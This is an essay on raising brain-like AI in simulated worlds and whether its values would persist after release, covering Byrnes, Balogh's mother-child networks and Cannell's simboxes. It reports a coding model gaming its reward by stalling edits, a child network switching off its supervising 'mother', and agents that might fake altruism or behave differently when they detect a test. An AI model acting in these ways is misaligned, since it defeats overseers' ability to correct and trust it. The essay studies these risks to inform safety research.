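# Raising brain-like AI in simulation, and whether its values would survive in the real world

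## What brain-like AI is and why its upbringing might be simulated

Brain-like AI is a hypothetical general artificial intelligence that would learn and choose by the same principles as the human brain. Researchers who expect one to be built have asked how it could come to care about people. One proposal is to give it something like human drives and then a childhood in a simulated world whose events its makers control. To be useful, it would eventually have to be released into the real world, where it would act and continue to learn.

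Suppose an AI spends the equivalent of twenty years in a simulated village, where it quarrels with some of its neighbours and sees some fall ill. It learns how to calm a frightened patient and comes to want the patient calm, even when nobody could check. Its makers are satisfied and put it to work in a real hospital. A year later it knows more medicine and handles people better. That does not settle whether it still wants them to be well, which is the question in dispute. No such AI exists, so the evidence has to come from people, robots and much simpler programs.

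### Innate drives and learned values

Much of this discussion draws on an account of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who set it out in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and has revised it several times since. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces almost nothing useful at birth and acquires its picture of the world, plans and habits from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed its circuits in advance, and they supply reflexes, innate drives and the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. On this view, squirrels and humans have much the same learning machinery, but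 squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering circuits reward different things.

The reward function is the fixed rule that scores experience. The human one evolved, but programmers would write the one for a brain-like AI. Byrnes describes a slot in the source code where they could put whatever they liked. Learned values are what the system comes to want or avoid through experience scored by that rule.

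Food shows the difference between an innate reward and a learned value. Eating when hungry is pleasant without any learning, but people who want a particular food, such as prinsesstårta, the Swedish cake Byrnes uses as an example, have usually eaten it before. The taste triggered an innate reward, the Learning Subsystem associated the thought of the cake with that reward, and the thought became attractive enough to prompt a plan for getting more. If the bakery then changes its recipe for the worse, the desire fades after a few disappointing slices, though hunger works exactly as before. This is called revaluation, where a new environment rewards the same thing differently and the learned value changes accordingly.

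Byrnes explains concern for other people in the same way. He traces every human desire, including compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function. But the hypothalamus has no concept of a friend or a colleague, so it cannot reward kindness to one. To explain how people come to care about others, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to use the Learning Subsystem's current representations to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. A neuroscientist's essay in Asterisk magazine uses laughter as an example. A baby laughs by instinct at a hint of danger in a safe setting, as in tickling or peekaboo. An assessor learns which thoughts precede the laugh, and the triggers grow more abstract with age, until an awkward or unexpected remark is enough. If an AI worked this way, its assessors would learn from simulated faces and voices,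 so the link between an innate drive and the idea of a person in pain would come from the simulation.

All of this is one researcher's synthesis, and Byrnes himself calls the division a hypothesis in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a post in the series. The Asterisk essay's author is sympathetic and had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, but the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". As support, it cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where an elaborate innate teacher would need them. The finding fits the theory, but a region can have many cell types for other reasons.

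Byrnes lists his opponents in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who would say that the cortex has evolved modules of its own. If they are right, developers who copied only the drives of the hypothalamus would leave out part of what makes people social. The essay *Social agency* provides another objection. It treats the plan to order a cake as a socially learned association, whereas Byrnes attributes it to the brain planning with its model of the world. If much human wanting works like that association, who an AI spends time with would matter more than the two-subsystem picture suggests, both in the village and after it.

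### Learning that does not stop

People learn throughout their lives, and a brain-like AI would too. This ability is commonly called continual learning. Kudithipudi, Pandit and colleagues (2022) looked to animals' ability to do this as a goal for machines and described the problem as largely unsolved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* defines continual learning as a model updating its behaviour as it receives new observations, without retraining from scratch and typically while trying to keep what it already knows.

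Today's language models mostly have a different life cycle. During a long period of training, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Then they freeze the weights, test the model and release it. Correcting the model in conversation doesn't change its weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, this was still true of frontier models in January 2026, and what looked like memory was stored text that a model could consult. One reason developers freeze the weights is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned before when it trains on something new. Another is that hostile users could easily corrupt a model that learned from everything they told it.

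During 2026 the freeze became less complete. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, first trains its model Composer in simulated coding environments and then retrains it on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes this second stage, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Engineers collect billions of tokens from live use, convert users' responses into rewards, update the weights, test the new version and release it, as often as every five hours. In a trial with live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

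Composer also learned a behaviour its makers had not intended. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it incurred no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The rate of editing would have collapsed if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward. Live experience had moved a model trained in simulation towards whatever its reward rule favoured in the new setting. This is a weak analogy for values, because a habit of asking questions is not the same as concern for anybody, and because Composer's engineers could rewrite the rule every few hours, which the makers of a freely acting AI might not be able to do.

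Other results from 2026 suggest the same thing. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that three models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game, although a model can improve at a game by using notes from earlier plays, without any change to its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers and let it work out a correction. The model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and changed its weights to weaken that pattern. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 mathematics problems the model had not seen.

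None of these systems learns as a person does, continuously and under a constant set of drives. Composer changes in batches that people inspect, and Fan's model changed in editing sessions that researchers arranged. But the trend toward models that keep learning is clear enough to affect how much a test before release is worth. If a model's weights change after the test, the public will use a different version from the one tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for such models, as Transformer reported. A simulated childhood has the same weakness when it is used as a test.

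### Why simulate a childhood

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series, Byrnes proposes that an AI with good values needs both suitable social instincts and suitable life experience. Experience alone is not enough, since people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving households and the animals did not develop human values. But even if developers installed the right instincts, the AI would still need the experience. The obvious source is a real family, but raising an AI that way would be slow.

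Computer hardware could probably run a brain-like AI many times faster than a brain. Simulated neighbours can keep up with that speed, but a human carer cannot, so thousands of hours of live conversation would take up most of the training time. Developers would have to repeat those hours at every attempt, and Byrnes expects that they may need many attempts. He also points out that a rival who decided, rightly or wrongly, to skip the conversations would finish first.

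In a simulation, developers can also restore the village to a particular morning, strengthen one drive or remove one event, and compare the adults that result. No study of human families allows nearly as much control. And if a young AI lies to someone or hits them, no real person is harmed. Reinforcement learning researchers already train an agent, watch what it does, and, if they dislike the result, switch it off and change the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this procedure to fail once an agent can foresee being switched off and plan around it, and a mistake made outside a simulation at that stage might be permanent. Containment is also the main attraction of Jacob Cannell's "simboxes", sealed simulated worlds for testing AI designs.

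Despite these advantages, the simulation still has to be realistic enough, and its simulated people may be the least realistic part. Jackson and colleagues observe that coding suits simulated training unusually well because a computer is easy to reproduce. Even there, they found a mismatch between training and real use, and its largest source was the user, who is much harder to simulate than the computer. This matters because a childhood meant to teach concern for people consists largely of interacting with them.

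### What might carry over

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting situation *x* during the simulated childhood and *q*(*x*) is the probability of meeting it after release, there is a shift whenever *p* and *q* differ. The shift is most dangerous in situations that are fairly likely after release but had almost no chance of arising in the simulation, because the system has no direct experience of them. The sim-to-real gap is the part of the shift caused by flaws in the simulation, such as skin that does not bruise or neighbours who never lie convincingly. Even a flawless simulation would leave some shift if, for example, the AI grew up in a village and then worked in a hospital, where it might control the drugs.

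On the AI's first day in the real world, its knowledge will be partly wrong, and so will some of its skills, such as lifting a patient or breaking bad news. If it keeps learning, it can correct both, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions and clumsy lifting leads to dropped patients. Its learned values have no such check. If it has stopped caring whether patients are comfortable, no failed prediction will correct that. Only its reward function can restore the concern, and only if that function still favours patients' comfort. The AI's values can therefore change for the worse while its skills survive or even improve. Researchers call one version of this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

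The reward function is code, so it carries over exactly unless someone, possibly the AI itself, edits it. But its effects can still change. Suppose it gives a reward whenever the AI perceives relief on a nearby face. In the village, relief nearly always followed help, but in the hospital it also follows sedatives and comforting lies. The same code now also rewards sedating people and lying to them, so revaluation can begin.

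A little notation makes the question more exact. Let *R* be the reward function, *C* the childhood environment and *W*(*t*) everything the AI has experienced in the real world by time *t* after release. Its learned values at that time are then some function of all three:

*V*(*t*) = *f*(*R*, *C*, *W*(*t*)).

Byrnes's recipe of instincts plus experience has the same form, with experience split into *C* before release and *W* after it. *W* has little effect on a model with frozen weights, but for a brain-like AI it grows every day while *C* stays the same size. The important questions are how strongly *V* still depends on *C* as *t* increases, and whether that dependence lasts until the AI has taken its irreversible actions.

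### Three views

On one view, an AI with the right drives needs only a good upbringing, because a caring childhood forms values that last into adult life. Jilk and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2017, but with a real family instead of a simulated one. Cannell's approach uses simulation mainly to compare designs, giving developers evidence about which kind of mind reliably grows up altruistic. Byrnes starts from the position, which he later qualifies, that the real world and the reward function together determine what a continual learner ends up wanting, and that its makers should mostly forget about its childhood.

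The three views part on several points:

- What the values are about. An AI that cared for its simulated neighbours might have learned to care about people in general, or only about those neighbours.
- Whether goals survive the move to reality as well as skills do.
- Whether new learning erases early values, or whether early values protect themselves by influencing what the AI seeks out and so what it learns next.
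- How lifelike simulated carers must be before a social mind can develop among them.
- How much people keep of a sheltered upbringing once they leave it, and how closely an AI would resemble them.
- Whether power changes motives. A villager who never had any gives little evidence about a hospital administrator.
- Whether the AI knew. If it had worked out that the village was a simulation, its kindness there may have been a response to a test.

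## The case that a good upbringing in simulation gives lasting values

The idea of bringing up a machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. He assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

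*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposes teaching a program in a simulated "kindergarten". The program, called the Learner, receives text from a scripted Teacher and a scripted Environment, a grid of cells with walls, water, apples and pears. The Teacher sets tasks, starting with repeating single characters and working up to finding an apple behind an obstacle, and gives a reward of 1 when the Learner's behaviour exactly matches an expected response. A Teacher this crude can pass on very little knowledge, but Mikolov and colleagues thought it would be enough because they wanted the Learner to pick up general methods of learning, as pupils do from artificial sums in primary school. The Learner would get the rest of its knowledge later, from real people and the internet.

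Their plan concerns skills much more than values. The Learner starts with no innate knowledge, and whoever controls the reward, first the Teacher and later human users, controls its motivation. In a remark that does bear on lasting values, they suggest that explicit reward could stop altogether in the Learner's "adulthood" and that habits such as curiosity would keep it learning for its own sake. They offer this as a hope and give no mechanism that would sustain a habit once nothing rewards it.

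### Drives first, then a family

Turing and Mikolov's team both wanted as little built-in mechanism as possible. The 2017 proposal by David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly would build in more, which makes it the strongest modern version of the idea. It concerns an AI that copies the brain's essential computations. They argued that it is reasonable to predict such an AI's behaviour by comparison with people, though not the behaviour of other AIs. Developers would work out the basic drives that make humans social and install them before raising the AI among people who care for it.

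Jilk and colleagues also suggested that social drives may be essential to cognitive development. If so, even developers who cared only about ability would have a reason to build them in. Byrnes thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work but would be slow, and he doubts that it is necessary. One of the Jilk paper's authors has since become more pessimistic, arguing that social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and that people with normal ones still behave badly when society doesn't restrain them.

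The case for simulation relies on the same kind of upbringing, with simulated people in place of the family. Whether they can do a family's job is a separate question. Even if they can, and the AI leaves the simulated village caring about others, defenders of this approach still have to explain why it would keep caring.

### Why early values might last

One explanation is that a learned value can outlive the reason for it. In a later chapter, *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, the same four researchers (Herd, Read and colleagues) borrow the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks that helping the poor is worthwhile. Helping was once a means to an afterlife, but long association with that goal gave it a reward value of its own. The former believer now finds new justifications for it.

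The desire to help the poor outlasted the faith, whereas the desire for prinsesstårta faded after a few bad slices. But the desire to help might have survived because something still rewarded it. Each bad slice gives a new reason to stop wanting the cake, while helping the poor may continue to bring gratitude and self-respect after the faith has gone. To find out whether reward explains the difference, one would need a person who went on helping for years with no reward of any kind, including private satisfaction, and it is hard to see how anyone could check for that.

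Early values may also shape the experience that could have changed them. What the AI wants today affects where it goes and what it attends to tomorrow, so its real-world experience, *W*(*t*) in the earlier notation, is partly its own doing. An AI that dislikes lying to patients will seldom lie to them, and so will seldom learn how much trouble lying can save. In this way the childhood *C* can keep influencing the learned values *V* long after it has become a tiny fraction of the AI's experience. This protection is incomplete, because an AI working in a hospital will still see plenty of other people lie and get away with it.

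The AI might also protect its values on purpose. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that gives permanent ecstasy and has no side effects. An agent that judges plans by its present goals would refuse the implant, because those goals would then go unmet, while an agent that adds up future reward would accept it. If a brain-like AI made its large decisions in the first way, it would turn down changes to its own concern for people. Byrnes notes that code is easier to edit than a brain, so such an AI might permanently lock in the desires of its childhood. It would lock in bad desires too. Herd and colleagues are not entirely convinced that the safeguard would work in practice, because predicting the full consequences of every thought may be too slow, and people mostly rely on quicker habits of evaluation.

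Herd and colleagues also describe a drawback of relying on upbringing, which they call motivation drift. The flexibility that lets an AI come to value helping the poor for its own sake could also lead it to value stamp collecting that way, even while people nearby go hungry. Developers could prevent this by fixing the AI's goals in code, but its understanding of the words in those goals would still change, which they call representation drift. An AI told to make people happy might at first use conventional methods, then conclude as it learned more that forcing heroin on them works better. Reducing one kind of drift makes the other worse. Herd and colleagues judge a human-like motivation system the easier and safer choice, so they accept that even lasting values would change a good deal.

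### The detached lever

The best-known objection is that good values come from something already in the child, not from the upbringing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this objection in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain pries a lever off an alien ship, carries it to his own and expects his ship to dematerialise as the alien one did. Yudkowsky compares loving parents to the lever and places the machinery in the child. He argues that people overlook the machinery because every child has it, whereas parents vary.

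The argument rests on a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense cold and connect it to hair growth. An onlooker who sees the fur grow after the cold credits the cold and misses the machinery. Returning kindness and absorbing a culture are also conditional responses that need built-in machinery, which is why, in Yudkowsky's example, a fish can't be raised as a Mormon. The response need not resemble its trigger: children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages come to speak a creole with a full grammar that nobody taught them. An AI that only wants paperclips lacks the machinery to respond to kindness with kindness, so being raised by loving parents would not change what it wants.

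Jilk and colleagues could reply that they would build the machinery in, but Yudkowsky had already argued against this. In his view, the human version is noisy and works, to the extent that it does, because evolution tested it over millions of years under particular conditions. Copying it faithfully would mean programming in a teenager's sullenness, testing of limits and resentment of low status, when a programmer who wants an AI to learn a rule could "just have the AI ask". He also argued that a conditional response is more complex than an unconditional one, so anyone able to program kindness that depends on good parents could more easily program unconditional kindness.

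That last step seems to me the weakest, or at least what holds for coats does not carry over well to AI. An animal's genes can specify fur without the animal having learned anything. If an AI has to learn what people are, programmers cannot specify kindness to people in the same way, and Herd and colleagues point out that nobody has a physical description of human happiness to use instead. The AI's kindness would then have to depend partly on experience. As for the sullen teenager, Byrnes proposes editing the drives before installing them, though he expects side effects. He thinks compassion and spite run on separable circuits. Part of the objection is still serious, because a good upbringing cannot make up for wrong drives and nobody yet knows how to write the right ones.

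### A network raised by another network

For a long time, no experiment accompanied these arguments. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the idea new publicity by proposing that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Entrepreneur, he did not know how giving AI these instincts could be achieved technically.

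*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reverses the roles by starting with the AI as the child, arguing that a machine must learn to care before it can care like a mother. Balogh, at Semmelweis University in Hungary, built a small simulated world in which a "mother" neural network trains a "child" network and then disappears.

This world has a few people in it, starting with Anna and Béla. At each step, someone has a 50% chance of asking for water, and the child network has two steps to bring it. The water may be clean or poisoned. The child network can give water to somebody, swap the water, do its own task for a reward, or do a faster version of that task that gives a slightly larger reward but uses up the time left to help. Bringing clean water to the right person earns a token of thanks worth 3. The outcome for the recipient is graded 1 if no harm occurs, 0.2 if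 the request is missed, and 0 if the recipient is poisoned. The rules set these grades, and neither network can change them.

An early version of the child network learned people by name, and it failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh therefore replaced names with roles. A role records whether someone needs help, how much time remains, the state of the water, and how the proposed action relates to the person in need. There are 27 roles, no matter how many people live in the world. The child network learns one number for each role, so what it learns with two people applies immediately to a hundred.

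During the upbringing, the mother network checks each action the child network proposes. If the action is harmful, the child's episode ends without reward and the mother's correct action replaces it. When the mother instead repaired the mistake and let play continue, the child could keep the reward for its own task and also receive the thanks for the mother's service, so it always gained by neglect. Ending the episode removed that gain, whatever the reward, and the child network learned within about one to two and a half mistakes, by a discounted count.

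The child network has to retain the mother's judgements after she is gone. It stores them as what Balogh calls a measure of acceptability, a number between 0 and 1 for each situation and action. The measure equals one minus the least harm the child can still guarantee after taking the action. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child does its own task first, nobody is hurt yet, but one step is not enough to both swap the water and serve it. The best the child can now guarantee is a missed request, so doing its own task scores 0.2. Swapping the water first scores 1, because the child can still serve it in the last step.

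Finally, a veto uses the measure to limit what the child network can do. It allows only actions that score at least ½, or the highest-scoring actions if none reach ½. The child network takes whichever allowed action brings it the most reward.

### Why the concern has to come from outside

Balogh proves a negative result that comes close to a formal version of the paperclip example. Suppose a network adjusts its internal numbers, θ, to increase *J*(θ), its expected reward from its own tasks, and each adjustment depends only on *J* and the starting value of θ. The labels that mark which outcomes harm the recipient do not appear in *J*, so changing them cannot alter any adjustment. Two worlds that differ only in what hurts people therefore produce the same learner. Balogh confirmed this by inverting every harm label, and the learner's path did not change.

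So at least one source in the learner's training has to depend on what happens to the other person. The theorem allows such sources to be common, and real upbringings are full of them, since people cry, thank and retaliate. In the water world, the token of thanks is one, but it keeps the child helpful only while it is worth more than the alternative. In the simulated village, the theorem requires that what the AI learns from depend on how the villagers actually fare.

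### Why a veto holds where a weighting fails

A designer might prefer something gentler than a veto, such as counting harmful actions at a fraction of their value. Let *g* be that fraction, *r* the ordinary reward for the child's own task, *R* the thanks, *V* the value of carrying on as a caring agent from the next step and γ the discount on the future. A harmful action that brings a one-off bonus *B* then wins whenever

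*g*(*B* + *r* + γ*V*) > *R* + γ*V*.

Solving for *B* gives the price at which the network will do harm:

*B* > (*R* + (1 − *g*)γ*V*)/*g* − *r*.

With *r* = 1 and *R* = 3, the reward needed to make the child act harmfully is 36 when harmful actions count for half, 3,391 when they count for a hundredth, and about 34 million when they count for a millionth. As long as *g* is above zero, some reward is large enough. A fixed penalty has the same defect, because a penalty of 1,000 fails once the reward for the child's own task exceeds 1,003.

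Raising the ordinary, repeated reward *r* also makes the caring future more valuable, so a large enough *r* defeats the weighting only if *g* is above about 0.936. But a single large enough bonus is enough to cause a disaster. The veto in effect gives forbidden actions a value of minus infinity, which no reward can outweigh. Balogh shows that other rules also have this property. For example, a rule could squeeze the values of all forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1 and those of all permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2. These rules work because permission comes first and reward only chooses among the permitted actions.

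This is a problem for a purely brain-like design. In Byrnes's account of people, compassion competes with other desires, so it works much more like a weight than a veto. A brain-like AI released into a hospital would face stronger temptations than any in its simulated village, and its upbringing alone would not guarantee that its concern for others outweighs them.

### After the mother leaves

In the main test of the upbringing, the child network's measure reached the required accuracy after sixteen updates, and Balogh then removed the mother. The child moved from a world of two people to one of four, with a new way of making requests, and the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the measure never permitted an action it should have forbidden. Harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, which is the unavoidable minimum because some situations begin with poisoned water and only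 one step left.

Balogh then let a bad influence that rates everything as fine help update the measure. If this influence has weight *f*, the score for neglecting a request moves towards 0.2(1 − *f*) + *f*, which reaches the veto's threshold of ½ at *f* = 3/8. The guarantee held at a weight of 35% and failed at 40%, after 27 updates. The child network took another 129 to 535 steps to exceed one wrong choice in a thousand, because it first had to learn which wrong choices the veto no longer blocked. A clean record during those steps would not have shown that the guarantee still held.

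An earlier test, which Balogh had preregistered, did not pass overall. Two of its criteria were badly posed, and one of these set the limit on harm below the minimum possible in the world. One run in five also kept causing avoidable harm because its measure covered only the immediate effect of an action. The test also showed that the veto is needed even when the measure is right. Without the veto, three of the five networks were still poisoning people at the end of the first phase because of habits they had formed earlier.

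A separate experiment, on further learning, added a second small world in which somebody awaits a reply and one word hurts them. Exact models of the two worlds, with no mother network, supplied the correct judgements for the 27 water roles and 21 speech roles. Balogh then trained the networks on a new objective designed to make them represent harmful and harmless speech alike. After each proposed change, a program searched for a new final layer that still made every judgement correctly, by a fixed margin and without overly large weights. If it found none, it tried smaller changes, and if those also failed, it discarded the step. In one run it discarded 72 of 120 steps.

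Balogh tested three protected networks from each of the 162 possible starting situations with two, three or four people, for a total of 486 episodes. All 270 speech episodes ended in a reply without the harmful word, and no avoidable harm occurred in any of the 486 episodes. In 54 water episodes some harm was already unavoidable, and the networks chose the lesser harm. Without the protection, two of the three networks came to forbid every action in some situations, and the other permitted the harmful word in 18 situations.

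The protected networks made the same choices as an exact calculation of future harm. Balogh's comparison also shows what this cost them:

| How the network chooses | Starts ending in avoidable harm (of 162) | Average reward for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned measure, protected during learning | 0 | 22.73 |
| Exact calculation of future harm | 0 | 22.73 |
| Check on immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
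| No check | 144 | 68.67 |

The network gave up about two thirds of its possible reward by caring. If reward could change a learner's values, a loss that large would push the learner to stop caring.

### From 27 roles to an open world

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because each episode lasts at most two actions and the result follows mathematically if certain conditions hold. The important question is how hard those conditions are to meet.

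The description of roles has to be complete. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old scores permitted 8 harmful actions, and with four people they permitted 96. Limiting the supply of water had a similar effect. Each addition introduced distinctions that the 27 roles lacked, so someone had to add them and certify the measure again. The guarantee therefore covers only a family of worlds described in advance, which can include newcomers but not new kinds of trouble. The child network also needs a correct model of what its actions lead to.

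The updates and the veto must also be protected. The child does not care about its supervisor. In a variant where the child network could switch the mother off, it did so whenever the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. Hinton has suggested that a caring AI would not want to stop caring, but Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism.

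Another of Balogh's trials makes it doubtful that the upbringing itself was what lasted. The mother network taught a rule that was too cautious in one place and incomplete in another. A child whose measure was frozen kept both faults. A child that went on learning from what happened to the recipient corrected both, and so lost part of its upbringing. A third, which also learned from its own reward, corrected the excess caution but exploited the gap in the rule in four runs out of five. The outcome depended on which source the measure was allowed to learn from after the mother had gone. This fits the drives-first recipe quite well, with the grades of harm serving as the innate drive. It gives much less support to the idea that the effects of a good childhood last on their own.

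A brain-like AI would not have this protection by default. Balogh's network keeps its reward separate from its measure of harm, but in Byrnes's model the reward function forms the learned values. Developers might add a similar barrier, but they would have to find the AI's concern for people inside a network that learned its own concepts, and then protect it as those concepts changed.

The four-person water world has 34 situations with seven possible actions in each, and its programmer described them all. No such list exists for a hospital, where a patient who says she is fine may be in need. An AI would have to recognise that from her voice and her chart before it could apply any measure of acceptability. Balogh leaves open whether a large model forms this kind of description of a situation internally. The child network also stayed in simulation, moving from a small artificial world to a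 slightly larger one with the same rules.

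## The case for testing designs in simulation before any release

Balogh's child network never left simulation because the experiment ended there, but Jacob Cannell would deliberately keep most simulated AIs inside. Cannell, who ran a startup and wrote about neuroscience and AI in his free time, published the plan in September 2022 as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, short for *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Developers would run small societies of AIs in a simbox, score each design for intelligence and altruism, improve the designs and test them again. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and Cannell thinks powerful AI is probably far more dangerous than either.

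The agents would generally be "born in the sim and die in the sim", though Cannell suggests storing any that deserve moral concern so that someone could revive them later. Developers would mainly take evidence about the design out of the simbox, and for most agents that evidence would be little more than a score. Cannell would allow developers to transfer a whole agent if its strategic value were high enough to justify the risk, though he doesn't specify a threshold. He imagines some altruistic agents "graduating" to the real world this way.

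### From self-interest to altruism

Cannell's agent starts life without concern for anybody. What drives it is empowerment, roughly the wish for control over its own future. Researchers measure this as the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later observation, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A child facing four doors that lead to four different places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors lead to the same place, the child has none, because the choice makes no difference. Cannell starts with this drive because useful rewards are rare early in life, while learning to move, talk and win allies helps with almost any later goal. He accepts that the drive is dangerous, since an agent with no other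 drive would pile up resources and power indefinitely.

An agent living among others can't gain much control without predicting what they will do, and predicting them well requires some idea of what they want. Cannell therefore expects an AI with a social upbringing to learn other people's values as a by-product. The harder problem is making the AI care about those values, since it could understand what people want without caring, as a con artist does.

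As with Byrnes's Thought Assessors, an innate drive has to connect to something the agent hasn't learned yet, and that may form in a different place in each agent. Cannell thinks evolution solved this problem with correlation-guided proxy matching. Babies have a crude innate face detector that responds to patterns as simple as a smiley face. As the cortex learns, some of its circuits come to represent faces much better, and they tend to fire when the crude detector does. That correlation lets the older part of the brain find them. If *p*(*t*) is the activity of the innate detector and *n*ⱼ(*t*) is the activity of learned circuit *j*, the brain in effect picks the *j* whose activity correlates best with *p* during a certain period of childhood. From then on, the drive benefits from any further learning in that circuit.

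For love, the innate detectors would respond to outward signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, dilated pupils and tone of voice, and bind to the agent's learned model of what somebody else is feeling. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes writes that the idea is on the right track. Cannell also describes a shortcut that evolution never had. Developers could raise some early agents, find the circuits that represent other agents' wants, and install pruned copies in the next generation as ready-made detectors. Either way, the innate circuits can bind to the wrong thing if the timing or surroundings of early life differ too much from what those circuits are suited to, as when a newly hatched gosling follows a person.

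Finally, control has to pass from empowerment to altruism. Cannell describes replacing the agent's own goal with a weighted average of other agents' goals, as the agent models them. One way to write the handover is

*U* = (1 − α)*E* + α Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ,

where *U*ᵢ is the agent's model of what person *i* wants, *w*ᵢ is that person's weight, and α rises from 0 in infancy to 1 in adulthood. Cannell would give more weight to people who are themselves altruistic, and perhaps to those whom the agent understands better. If α rises too early, the agent may learn too little about the world or about other people. If it rises too late, the developers have a powerful selfish agent, which may not let it rise at all. Cannell calls this balance the central difficulty and expects altruism scores to fluctuate during childhood.

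Cannell also proposes a simplification: the agent could aim to empower other people instead of learning their detailed values. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques tried something similar in simple environments in 2021. Cannell regards their work as proof of the basic idea, though their agents did not have to find other people's goals inside a learned model of the world. Byrnes objects that people want power in order to use it. An AI that always wanted them to have more options later would never want them to use those options now, and might even edit their desires until they wanted only power. Cannell replies that the AI could learn people's short-term wants directly and use empowerment only for the long term. Byrnes also thinks such a motive might not show until long after the AI took charge. If so, an AI with this motive could pass a simulated test that stopped when it took charge.

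### The supreme-power test

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be fantasy worlds in which magic replaces technology, with spells for doomsday weapons and for raising the dead. In the last and largest test, the agents grow up, cooperate and compete until one gains power over the world. In Cannell's example, the winner can then either give up its own life to revive everyone else and empower them permanently, or keep permanent power while everyone else stays dead.

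The test goes this far because weak agents have selfish reasons to be kind, since they need allies and fear revenge. A ruler with total power has no such reasons unless it believes a god is watching. Cannell hopes to prevent that belief by carefully designing the simulated world's religions. An agent would be judged by what it does after conquest, not for the conquest itself, because an altruistic agent might take over to stop a selfish one.

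Random panels of people would watch the agents and rate their altruism. Developers would combine the ratings and train narrow AI programs to predict them. These programs could then score far more lives than people have time to watch. The judges could also inspect an agent's thoughts, including any inner monologue. Byrnes likes this idea but warns that a monologue can leave out important things, and his own is full of made-up terms that nobody else would understand.

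Cannell also proposes a score that does not depend on human judges. Developers would run several worlds in parallel, each with its own winner, then copy out the losers, living or dead, and let them choose which winner's world to be revived in. This resembles the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which measures how much better or worse off a person's decision leaves everyone else.

Because the agents never see their ratings, they cannot learn to please the judges, and Cannell expects this to avoid the usual problems of deception during training. But the developers keep the designs that score well, so over many rounds they could select designs that only look altruistic to the judges. Peter McCluskey raises a related worry in *Blog post review* (2022), his review of Cannell's essay. Human altruism is partly a desire to appear virtuous, and an AI that copied this part might fill the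 world with beings that look like flourishing humans but lack something no observer can easily check. Making agents choose between dying for everyone and ruling alone would catch a crude egoist but would be much less useful for detecting this failure.

### Why less has to survive the move

Under Cannell's proposal, developers would mostly discard the agent that passed the test and raise a new one of the same design in the real world, just as a carmaker scraps the car it crash-tested and sells others of the same model.

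This plan discards the simulated childhood *C* and the values *V* it produced, but keeps the reward function *R* and the learning machinery. Suppose fifty agents of the same design grow up in different villages, and each comes to care about its neighbours. A fifty-first agent, raised among real people, only needs to learn who is around it and what they want, and come to care about them, as the others did. It doesn't need to remember the villagers or be fond of village life. This is why Cannell wants the test agents to deal with many kinds of beings with many kinds of values.

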